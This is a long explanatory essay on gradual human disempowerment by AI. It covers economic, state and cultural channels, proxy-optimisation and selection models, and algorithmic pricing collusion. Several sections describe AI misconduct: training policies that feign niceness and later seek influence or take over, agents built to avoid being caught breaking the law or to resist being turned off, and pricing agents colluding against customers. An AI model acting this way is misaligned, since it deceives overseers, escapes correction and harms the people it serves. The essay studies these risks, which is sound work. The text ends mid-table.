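Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an essay that instead predicts that each person's share of wealth will stay frozen if everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, because every fortune will then grow at the same rate. This would be true only if everyone could buy the same investments and no newcomer could build a fortune from nothing. Millidge's history suggests that neither condition holds when an economy is changing quickly.

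But the aristocrats lost ground to other people, who could own factories and wanted to. AI systems currently can't own anything, and Davidson sees no competitive reason to let them. An owner who tells an AI system to make as much money as possible and never checks on it can move just as fast as one who lets it keep the money. Millidge's leak requires AI agents that build up capital of their own. Millidge considers agents that automate a business process relatively safe, but worries about agents with coherent long-term aims that can copy and support themselves. The history therefore shows how owners of old capital can lose to owners of new capital, but not how people would lose to machines without long-term aims.

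Commenters on Millidge's essay also disagreed about how badly the aristocrats did. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this leaves out the many families that revolutions and land reforms ruined. Millidge expects most people to be much better off than today even as their share shrinks towards zero, so rich heirs are consistent with the argument, as an example of relative disempowerment.

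Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it. In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit argued that the state would matter more once people lived off investments and benefits. Davidson asked why, since property already depends on the state. Duvenaud, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered that people who lose their savings can still earn a living if they can work, but pensioners who lose their pensions might starve. A population that lives entirely off capital likewise has no other income if the law changes.

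Duvenaud also pointed out that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, even with an AI adviser. But as another commenter replied, rules about who may invest exclude AI systems at least as much as they exclude people. These rules help a small group of people get richer than everyone else, which Davidson expects to happen anyway.

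Kulveit's remaining objection is that people can own an income without controlling it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that began collecting customs in about the 13th century. Kings at that time had a lot of say in the charges and could spend the money. The authority still carries the king's title, but he now has almost no say in what it charges or how the money is spent.

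These replies are a good reason for people who own little to worry. They are less convincing about large owners, who could afford good advice and would have a strong interest in keeping control.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Governments need people's labour and military service as well as their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that states became more responsive partly because they relied on their citizens for all three. A government that needs a motivated army, for example, has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and needs most of the population to obey most laws without being forced.

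Suppose a president orders the army to fire on a crowd. Generals and officers have to pass on the order, and soldiers have to shoot. Any of them can refuse, and some may have relatives in the crowd. If enough of them refuse, the president may lose power. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would remove most of these people from the chain of command. Because the machines would follow orders, this would be dangerous even if they had no ambitions of their own.

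Governments have ordinary reasons to replace officials and soldiers with AI. Software can reduce delays by processing claims at night, and it can apply the same policy in every office. AI systems that work as intended don't take bribes or build up rival centres of power. A country that keeps people in its army and ministries may also fall behind countries that automate them. But officials who use their judgement can stop a badly written rule from hurting someone, and a government that replaces them loses this protection.

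Governments do serve some people whose work they don't need. Democracies spend a lot on pensioners, for example, but pensioners vote, and most workers have parents and expect to grow old. Voting and affection can therefore protect people who no longer work while the rest of society still does. Nobody has seen whether they would protect a whole population that no longer works.

Davidson accepts that citizens could lose influence this way but points out that somebody would gain it. If a president no longer needs soldiers' consent, the president becomes more powerful. Kulveit doubts that leaders would keep this power. If a government's AI systems served the state as an institution, its leaders would end up approving whatever the systems recommended. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and both citizens and the rest of the state would fight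 that.

Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't notice they were losing control and change the systems' instructions. Krueger, another of the paper's authors, thinks they might notice and accept it. A leader might be happy to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI take over afterwards. Once some leaders made that bargain, others would have to make similar ones to keep up. This is possible, but only if leaders care very little about what happens after they are gone, or fear their rivals so much that they have no choice.

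### Did kings lose power gradually?

Kulveit compares such leaders to the British monarch, in whose name the government still does many things. One commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power subtly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. His son accepted more restrictions when he regained the throne. James II defied Parliament again, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted much narrower powers. The American colonies broke away by force, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. After this, British kings gave up their remaining powers when Parliament asked. The commenter thought the closest AI equivalent would be machines violently taking over a few countries and the others then surrendering, which is much more like a traditional takeover.

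Writers may have had a less visible influence. Most of the best were commoners, and the aristocrats who read them were sometimes sincerely persuaded to share power. Another commenter argued that medieval kings had never had the power they claimed. In this account, lords put up with a king because he settled their disputes, and that reason for having kings disappeared when they began to gather real power for themselves.

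The British monarchy shows that an office can keep its palaces and its formal role in signing laws long after it has lost its power. But it is poor evidence that power can be lost without anyone trying to take it, since Parliament was trying to. The account of the medieval lords is closest to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, because it explains the king's position by how much other people needed him, though the lords also had their own aims and could plan.

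### What happened in countries with oil

Countries that live off oil, which political scientists call rentier states, are a better test because their governments already get much of their money without taxing citizens. In the standard theory, rulers use the oil money to buy support and fund a strong security force, while citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government and less power to insist on one. Kulveit and colleagues expect income from AI to have a similar effect.

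There is good evidence that oil does this in autocracies. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reviews hundreds of studies and concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. At the time of the review, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Ross also cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies that found that oil has a robust negative effect on democracy.

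Sceptics suggest that the causation may run the other way, for example if bad governments extract oil faster. Ross replies that companies avoid investing in badly governed countries, so these countries tend to find and pump less oil, which would make any resource curse look weaker than it is. But most oil-rich countries that have not become democracies are in the Middle East and North Africa, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from oil and how much from the region's history.

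The evidence about existing democracies is mixed. Some studies that Ross reviews found that oil makes democracies more stable, others found no such effect, and a few found that the effect depends on how rich the country is and how strong its institutions are. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) find that oil's harm depends on the rule of law and returns if the rule of law gets worse. Kurtz's *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* finds that only oil that is cheap to produce and very profitable goes with worse political outcomes. The oil that costs the most to extract may even go with slightly more democracy.

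Guyana is a recent test of the resource curse. ExxonMobil found huge oil deposits off its coast in 2015, and the national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. Swenson and Schmoll (2026) chose Guyana for *Ballots over Barrels* because a resource curse should appear there if it appears anywhere. The country was a fragile democracy with deep ethnic divisions, and it was becoming one of the most oil-dependent in the world.

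Its democracy was in trouble before it had much oil income. In 2014, the year before the oil discovery, the president suspended parliament to avoid losing a vote. In 2020, when oil production had barely started, a rival party was governing, and it lost an election and refused for five months to leave office. Swenson and Schmoll blame winner-take-all elections in a divided society and politicians' weak commitment to democracy. The 2025 election, held with oil money flowing, was less contentious than the one in 2020. But the country has had oil income for only a few years, and the damage could still come later.

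The oil evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Kulveit and colleagues make. Money that doesn't come from citizens seems to help autocrats stay in power, but it doesn't reliably turn democracies into autocracies. Kurtz's finding also suggests that AI's political effect would depend heavily on how profitable it is. A few data centres might bring in money almost as easily as a cheap oil field, or competition between AI companies might keep their profits low.

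The comparison with oil states might also understate the danger. An oil state may not need its citizens' taxes, but it still needs soldiers, police and officials. If AI replaced them as well, a government would depend on its people less than any oil state does today. No historical case shows what such a government would do, or whether strong courts and elections would still restrain it.

### Ideas that no longer need people

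Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas, habits, stories and beliefs that compete to spread. These don't have to be good for people, but until now they have all needed living human hosts, which has limited the harm they can do. A religious sect that told its members to stop eating would soon have no one left to spread its beliefs. Less extreme ideas face a similar limit if they badly weaken the communities that hold them, because those communities lose out to others.

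AI can remove this limit by writing, recommending and repeating ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and occasionally hostile character that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and it spread without anyone planning it, partly because language models could reproduce it so easily.

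Davidson agrees that AI weakens the old limit but expects people to keep control as customers. AI may produce most films, songs and arguments, but people with money will decide which ones they want. Someone who spends all day on addictive videos will visibly do badly, and others will copy people who are doing well. Most people also have a strong instinct to stay alive, so few are likely to adopt an ideology that calls for human extinction.

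Kulveit replied that this treats people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely creates them. Whoever produces most of the culture helps decide what customers will want. Kulveit gave the example of anonymous Twitter accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money, that influence right-wing discussion in the US. Kulveit thinks they also influence Elon Musk, who has more than ten million times their wealth. Davidson answered that people would still own the AI systems that make culture. But owners don't always choose what is good for an audience, and Duvenaud pointed out that people already produce clickbait because it pays.

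A commenter was more hopeful, arguing that AI could make good writing cheap enough for every side to have it. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because no writer on its own side was as witty. With AI, even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of the systems producing content, their work might be about as engaging as everyone else's, and people could then choose what they agreed with. This works only if people see both kinds of work, and they may not if the same few companies decide what everyone sees.

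Davidson's argument about copying successful people works well for ideas that hurt the people who hold them, as with phone addiction, but badly for ideas that help their holders and spread the harm over everyone else. In the example of the ten firms, the first manager to drop human review gains an advantage, so other managers might copy that manager's belief that such checks are old-fashioned. Davidson describes something similar when trying to build the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, in which people adopt ideologies that justify handing over control because the handovers raise their own position. Davidson finds this coherent but doubts that culture would change that much.

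### When losses in one domain spread to another

People who lose some influence in one domain could use another to get it back. Voters can regulate companies, and customers can boycott a company that supports an unpopular government. Kulveit and colleagues think these connections can just as easily do harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence laws and public attitudes. A company that makes money by replacing workers can likewise use that money to lobby against rules that would slow it down and to run advertising that makes replacing them seem normal.

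Fixing a problem in one domain can also make people depend more on another. In the earlier example, the economy produces 1,000, of which 100 goes to wages and 900 to capital. If the government taxes capital income at 50% and gives the 450 to workers, they have 550, far more than the 60 they started with, but 82% of it comes from the government. If the government stopped paying, it would keep the 450, and the machines would go on producing. When output was 100, a government that let its workers starve would have ruined itself, because most of that output came from human work.

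To reduce this dependence, Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI once to give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. People would then have an income that the government didn't have to renew each year. To replace the whole 450, they would have to own half of all the capital in the economy. They would still need courts to protect their investments and a government that didn't repeal the law. But openly taking property from an entire population would probably be harder than quietly cutting a benefit.

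Davidson also asked why feedback between the three domains wouldn't reinforce their good behaviour, since they start out serving people fairly well. For example, people with money would keep their political influence and use it to protect their money. Krueger replied that the feedback could easily go the other way. He was most worried about the idea that it is good to hand power to AI as fast as possible, which could spread through companies and governments before anyone had lost a job.

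The total loss of influence depends on how much a loss in one domain reduces people's influence in others. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and a loss in either the economy or the state causes a loss half as large in the other. They then lose 5 points of influence over the state, followed by another 2.5 over the economy, and so on. The losses eventually total about 13 points in the economy and 7 in the state. If each loss instead caused a larger one in the other domain, the losses would keep growing until people had no influence left.

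Kulveit and colleagues call for early warning signs of such feedback but don't estimate its strength. They argue that one domain might be unable to rescue another even if the domains have little effect on each other. Companies, governments and families would each have their own reasons to use AI in place of people, so human influence could shrink in all three at once.

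## How systems without plans come to act against people's interests

An institution that no longer needs people won't necessarily treat them badly. A government that gets its revenue from machines could keep paying pensions out of habit if nothing pressured it to stop. That pressure could come from a planner. It could also come from proxy optimisation, in which a system keeps raising a number that measures only part of what people want, or from selection, in which whatever grows or spreads fastest becomes more common, whether or not anyone wants it to.

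### Getting what you can measure

Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and keep the ones that work, because you find out quickly whether they did. But you can't quickly measure whether you have helped Bob work out if electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, so you have to understand why your advice would turn out well.

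Christiano expects society to rely more and more on the first kind of goal, with results like these:

| What people measure | What people want | Where Christiano expects this to lead |
|---|---|---|
| Company profits | Value for customers | Companies manipulate customers, capture regulators, extort and steal |
| Wealth on paper | Real control over resources | Advisers persuade investors that their money is changing the world when it isn't |
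| Complaints and reported crime | Less crime | Police hide failures, suppress complaints and coerce citizens |
| Whether laws seem to help | Laws that do help | People lose the ability to see the problems |

Companies and police forces already chase measurable targets, and machine learning would make the problem worse because it can search through far more strategies than people can. At first, people would notice the damage and respond by choosing better measures or banning the worst abuses. Christiano thinks these fixes would eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, so people would hand them over to systems that also use trial and error to pursue measurable goals. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind. Most people really would get richer for a while, so there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

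The argument depends mainly on the prediction that people will lose the ability to make repairs. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the essay, doubted that a society that people only partly controlled would last. In his view, people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like the manipulation of users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose almost all control. Christiano also thought the period described in Part I might be short, but he considered it the last chance to prevent something worse.

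### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of when an incomplete goal does harm. It describes the world by L attributes, all of which people value. True utility, U, and a cost, C, both rise with each attribute. C can't exceed a fixed limit, so at some point getting more of one attribute means accepting less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. People can't write down everything they care about, so they give a machine a proxy that counts only J of the L attributes. The machine then changes the world bit by bit until the proxy can't go any higher.

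Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of these four quantities. To represent users' limited attention, the example caps the sum of the quantities' squares at 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose that revenue and engagement quality both start at 1, that diversity and well-being both start at 7, and that nothing can fall below zero. If the system treats the two attributes in each pair alike, it passes through these points:

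| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system helps at first, but by the third row it has undone all the good it did. The last step does the most damage, wiping out what remains of diversity and well-being, while raising the proxy by only 1%, the smallest gain of any step. Someone who watched only the proxy would see improvement at every step.

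Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this kind of process converges, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. The proof doesn't depend on how the machine searches, so in the example, a program that made one small improvement at a time would reach the same result as one that planned every step in advance.

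A proxy could leave out human influence. For example, a ministry might measure how many benefit claims it clears and what each one costs, but not whether its officials could still run the service without the software. Keeping officials in practice takes time and money, so a process that optimised only the two measured numbers would cut this practice as far as it could, even if nobody wanted the ministry to depend on the software.

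A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a means to the goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that gets a large reward for reaching its goal but must then spend a long time elsewhere before it can get that reward again. Suppose the reward is 100 and the system can collect it at most once every 50 steps, an average of 2 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 per step for staying at a stepping stone on the way, the system gets the most reward by staying there forever.

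### When optimising a proxy does no harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimising a proxy can push true utility below any given level under two conditions. First, any change, taken far enough, must become either impossible with the available resources or harmful. Formally, for every utility level, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. This is often true when each extra unit of something is worth less than the last or takes more resources. Second, at least one attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough.

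Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. Suppose people value happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally, so that true utility is x + y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. A machine that maximises only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, for a utility of about 4.25. This leaves people worse off if x and y both started at 3, for a utility of 6, but better off if both started at 2, for a utility of 4.

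Compactness holds in both the harmful case and the helpful one, so it can't distinguish them. It also rules out any world where there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though a proxy could clearly do harm there.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, under which fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition holds if some feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every feasible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. For example, it fails when happiness and beauty both start at 2, but holds when both start at 3, because no feasible world without beauty then has a utility above 4.25, which is below the starting utility.

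Whether Actual Balance holds for human influence therefore depends on whether secure comfort could make up for losing it, which people dispute.

These results describe where a fixed proxy leads in the long run, not how quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they regularly switch the proxy to the attributes that matter most at that moment, provided that the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than they can react. Another option is to make the machine leave everything outside the proxy as it is. Neth objects that both remedies require people to measure the things that led them to use a proxy. Neth has more hope for the cruder method of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy.

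That method requires only that people can tell when things are getting worse and can turn the system off. Christiano expects them to lose both abilities, but the model includes no cause for either loss. The model explains why a system with no plan might do harm, but competition or dependence would have to explain why people let it continue.

### How selection can change an industry

Proxy optimisation requires someone to choose what to measure. Selection doesn't require even that. Let x be the share of an industry's output that comes from firms that delegate their decisions to AI. In each period, these firms' output is multiplied by a growth factor d, and the output of firms run by people is multiplied by h. The share in the next period is then

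x′ = xd / (xd + (1 − x)h)

Evolutionary theorists call this the replicator rule. Suppose delegating firms grow 10% faster, so that d is 1.1 times h. The ratio of their output to everyone else's then grows by 10% each period. If they begin with 1% of the industry, this ratio is 1 to 99. They have half of the industry when 1.1ᵗ = 99, or

t = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 periods

If each period is three months, this takes 12 years. Their share rises from 1% to 1.1% in the first period and is still only 9% after six years. It reaches half six years later.

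No firm intends this outcome or even has to change its mind for it to happen. The share rises only because some firms grow faster than others, and firms run by people might be growing too.

The process can continue even when it is bad for everyone, as with the ten firms that dropped human review. Selection depends on how firms do compared with one another. If each new handover slows every firm's growth by the same proportion, d is still 1.1 times h, so the delegating firms' share rises exactly as before, even if the whole industry is shrinking.

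The result depends heavily on the size of the advantage. If delegating firms grew only 1% faster, they would need about 462 periods to reach half, which is over a century if each period lasts three months. If a tax or the cost of lawsuits reduced their growth factor by more than 9.1%, their share would fall. The advantage might also shrink by itself, for example if customers began to pay more to deal with people. The replicator rule describes the effect of a lasting advantage, but it doesn't provide evidence that delegation has one.

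### Would selection make AI systems selfish?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies this reasoning to AI systems themselves. Natural selection can occur outside biology, wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems already differ from one another, developers build new ones from the designs and data of old ones, and companies copy whatever sells.

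Hendrycks then argues that the systems that spread fastest will tend to be selfish. For example, suppose one company tells its AI agent not to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. Similarly, if one system is easy to turn off and another is so embedded in a company's daily work that turning it off would be very disruptive, the second is more likely to still be running in ten years.

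Neither system has to want to survive. Hendrycks compares them to the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats it and becomes the fluke's next host. The fluke doesn't understand what it is doing, but the behavior spread because flukes whose ants climbed left more descendants.

But Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly, for any behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense. An AI that takes over a task and leaves people without jobs counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a human. The claim that competition will produce selfish systems in this sense is easier to support than Hendrycks's further prediction that they will deceive people and seek power. Hendrycks acknowledges in an appendix to the paper that selfishness doesn't necessarily involve seeking power, or even self-preservation.

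Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine* that people choose which AI systems to copy. Farm animals also compete to reproduce, but farmers decide which ones do and often choose docile ones. AI developers have more control than farmers because they can predict some of the effects of a change, redesign a system from scratch and borrow ideas from rivals. The more that intelligent choices direct the process, the less it resembles natural selection, and customers may well choose obedient systems. However, Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AI systems could be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

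Hendrycks had already replied to a version of this objection in his appendix. He argued that people may formally make the choice, but competition forces them to choose whatever keeps them in business. They may also become too dependent on a system to replace it, just as nobody can now shut down the internet and rebuild it with better security.

Evolutionary biologists have since joined the debate. In a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which AI systems reproduce, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They warn that AI that can evolve could become dangerous long before it matches human intelligence. Boudry, discussing the paper in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), accepts the distinction but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than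 they suggest.

Docile AI systems can still displace people, so domestication gives good reason to doubt that the market will produce hostile machines but much less reason to doubt gradual disempowerment. In the Highland Clearances of the 18th and 19th centuries, Scottish landlords evicted tenant farmers to make room for sheep, which were more profitable. The sheep were tame, and the landlords had chosen them. Similarly, AI systems could displace people in the replicator example even if every delegating firm chose its own systems and those systems obeyed it.

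### Do patterns that seek influence have to plan?

In Part II of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes a more dangerous kind of selection, which happens during training. Developers try out huge numbers of policies, or ways of behaving, and keep those that score well. Some of these policies might try to expand their own influence, as corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth do. They would score well because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. If developers then tested for policies that seemed nice, they would favour those best at seeming nice.

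Christiano finds it very plausible that this would happen by default. But he notes that training changes policies gradually, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough to seek influence successfully.

Some patterns can spread without any planning, as when a weed takes over a field or a company that reinvests all its profits takes over a market. But the policies in Part II have to understand that doing well on tests will bring them influence. Later, they have to recognise when people can no longer recover from a breakdown, and only then stop cooperating.

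Trial and error is a poor way to learn that last step. Bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic because the drug kills some of them and spares others over many generations, but a breakdown from which people can never recover happens at most once, so no system can learn from an earlier one. Without many realistic rehearsals, a system would need foresight to wait for the right moment, which would make it a strategic planner. Many brittle systems could still fail together by accident, but then there would be no reason to expect the survivors to hold on to power.

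Shulman complained that the essay's wording led readers to imagine an ending with no robot armies. Vox, for example, had described Part I as a future in which people become irrelevant. Shulman pointed out that by then any effective army would be made up of robots, so whether AI systems were pursuing bad proxies or seeking influence, they would end up controlling military force that people couldn't overcome.

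Christiano agreed that robot armies were important to Part II. In Part I, he expected that developers could prevent obvious violence, for example by training systems to produce results that people would find acceptable on video. The videos would still look fine after people had lost control. But he expected a robot takeover to follow, perhaps within a year or so.

Christiano's slow scenario may therefore begin as gradual disempowerment and end as something closer to the usual AI takeover. Generals could hand the army over to AI one decision at a time, for the same reasons that companies hand over purchasing. Competitive delegation alone wouldn't turn the army against people, but a strategic planner or a badly chosen proxy for security could.

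### How pricing programs learned to keep prices high

Experiments with pricing software test whether programs can act against people's interests without a plan. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes algorithmic collusion as independent pricing programs learning to keep prices above the competitive level, and dates the idea to around 2015. The best-known experiment is by Calvano and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020).

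They simulated a market in which each seller let a Q-learning program set its price. The program knows nothing about customers, costs or how its rival works. It has only a table of numbers. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, the table has a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices that the sellers could have charged in the last round, and a column for each price that the program could charge next. Each number, Q, is an estimate of how much profit that choice will eventually bring. After each round, the program updates the number for the choice it just made:

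new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the next row)

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ sets how much the future counts. At first, the program often picks prices at random, then it increasingly picks the price with the highest Q.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is what sellers would make under normal competition and 100% is what they would make by acting as a single monopoly. Two programs reached about 85% on average. For example, if sellers would make $100 under competition and $150 as a monopoly, the programs would make about $142. The figure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

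The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to lower its price, the other lowered its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The retaliation made undercutting unprofitable. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and they could communicate only through their prices.

The pricing programs in this experiment had no model of the market and no plan, but they gave the next round 95% as much weight as the current one. If a program gave weight only to the current round, later punishment wouldn't affect its choices, so it would undercut its rival whenever that raised its immediate profit. The experiment therefore shows that programs can learn to exploit customers without planning, but not that they can do so without giving weight to the future.

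The programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price change every five minutes, 500,000 rounds would take almost five years, and a real market would change a lot in that time. Firms could train their programs in a simulation first, but their rivals might not behave like the simulated ones.

Some evidence comes from real markets. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They couldn't see which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Profit margins rose at stations with local competitors, but not at those without. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This is what you would expect if the software weakened competition, though the researchers couldn't see how it worked.

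Earlier research cited in *Institutional AI* (2026) found that pricing software was also widespread among sellers on Amazon Marketplace, which implies that much of the competition there is between programs.

If pricing software does raise prices, it harms customers, who didn't choose it, even though it may be working exactly as its owners want. But the customers lose money rather than control. Regulators can still investigate, and sellers can still turn the software off, though they have little reason to if it's making them more money.

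### Do language models do the same?

Pricing agents built on language models can reach high prices without a long period of trial and error in the market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Fish and colleagues in which such agents did so quickly, although their instructions didn't mention collusion. Small changes in the wording of those instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents' written plans suggested that they were partly trying to avoid a price war.

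Language-model pricing agents are a poor test of whether harm requires planning, because they can plan, though only within a task. A language model can predict a price war before it has sold anything, because its training data includes descriptions of price wars. A Q-learning program updates a table from its own results, so it has to cut prices to learn that price cuts lead to punishment.

*Institutional AI* describes two other forms of tacit cooperation. In a 2024 study, language-model agents with a memory of past rounds divided up the markets for several products without communicating directly. Affonso (2026) found that shopping platforms and sellers can independently learn strategies that fit together to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping assistants. A customer could then pay more even though the platform and seller never made an agreement.

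Researchers disagree about how much of this would happen in real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most earlier studies used identical or nearly identical agents in very simplified markets. Real companies use different models, give them different instructions and have different information about their rivals' past prices. The paper's mathematical model shows that differences in patience alone make high prices harder to maintain, because the least patient seller is the most tempted to undercut the others. A market where every seller used a copy of the same patient AI model would not have this protection.

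## Whether the risk remains if language models never plan well

Language models in late 2026 plan well when given a complete description of the problem, but less reliably when the work is long and open-ended. Their reputation for being unable to plan comes from older tests such as PlanBench, where early models couldn't reliably solve block-stacking puzzles that use at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves.

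In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave newer models much harder problems. They used the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard format that lists the objects, the possible actions, the starting situation and the goal. In a delivery problem, for example, a truck in Paris has to take a package to London, driving only between connected cities. They generated 360 new problems of eight types, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of over 1,000 steps, and used a separate program to check every plan. They also made a second version of each problem, replacing every meaningful name with a random string.

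| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised familiar puzzles despite the random names, so it may have remembered similar ones from training. But its total fell only from 141 to 134 on the four of eight puzzle types it never recognised. Conventional planners are still better at finding the shortest plan. They also run on a single processor core, while the language models need large clusters of chips.

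Real work rarely comes with a complete list of possible actions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a different measure for such work, described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

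Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), and the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. But some tenfold increases are harder than others. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

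Models do worse when the work needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated the test designs of a recent model, Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

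Results inside AI companies are similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. The tasks agents can complete are much shorter when more reliability is required. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a benchmark-based estimate that agents succeed at 80% of tasks lasting 26.7 hours with figures from real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. The two kinds of figure don't measure quite the same thing, because real assignments depend on context that a newcomer lacks and their success is harder to define.

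These results all concern task planning and don't show whether a model would plan against people. They do show that language models already plan well on some problems, so whether the risk would remain if they never did is largely a counterfactual question. The question is still useful because progress on open-ended work might stall, and because the answer shows which parts of the case for gradual disempowerment depend on planning.

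### An argument that doesn't need good planners

The argument that the risk would remain has four steps:

1. People hand over a decision when this benefits them, even if it harms everyone else.
2. The benefit depends on how well the system does the job, not on whether it has a long-term strategy.
3. If a job needs a longer plan than the system can make, a person, an organisation or conventional planning software can supply it.
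4. Enough handovers together remove the leverage that made institutions serve people.

The first step requires very little AI capability. In the example of the ten firms, the calculation did not depend on how the software worked. The software may not even have to cost less than a worker's wages. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI systems. If a clerk costs $50,000 in wages and $10,000 in payroll taxes, an employer saves $5,000 by switching to software that does the same work for $55,000.

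The second step is right about strategy, but many jobs need task planning. A system that can answer a customer's question but can't organise a factory move can replace only some of a company's staff. Poor planning therefore limits how many decisions people have a reason to hand over, but they still have a reason to hand over those that need little planning.

The third step says that dividing up the work can get around this limit. Imagine a project that takes one person 120 hours, which a manager splits into 30 pieces of four hours each. An AI agent always succeeds at ten of them, always fails at ten, and succeeds half the time at the other ten. It could never finish the project alone. But suppose the manager spends half an hour describing and checking each attempt, and does a piece by hand once the agent has failed it for good:

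| Pieces | Average attempts per piece | Manager's time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 that always succeed | 1 | 5 hours |
| 10 that succeed half the time | 2 | 10 hours |
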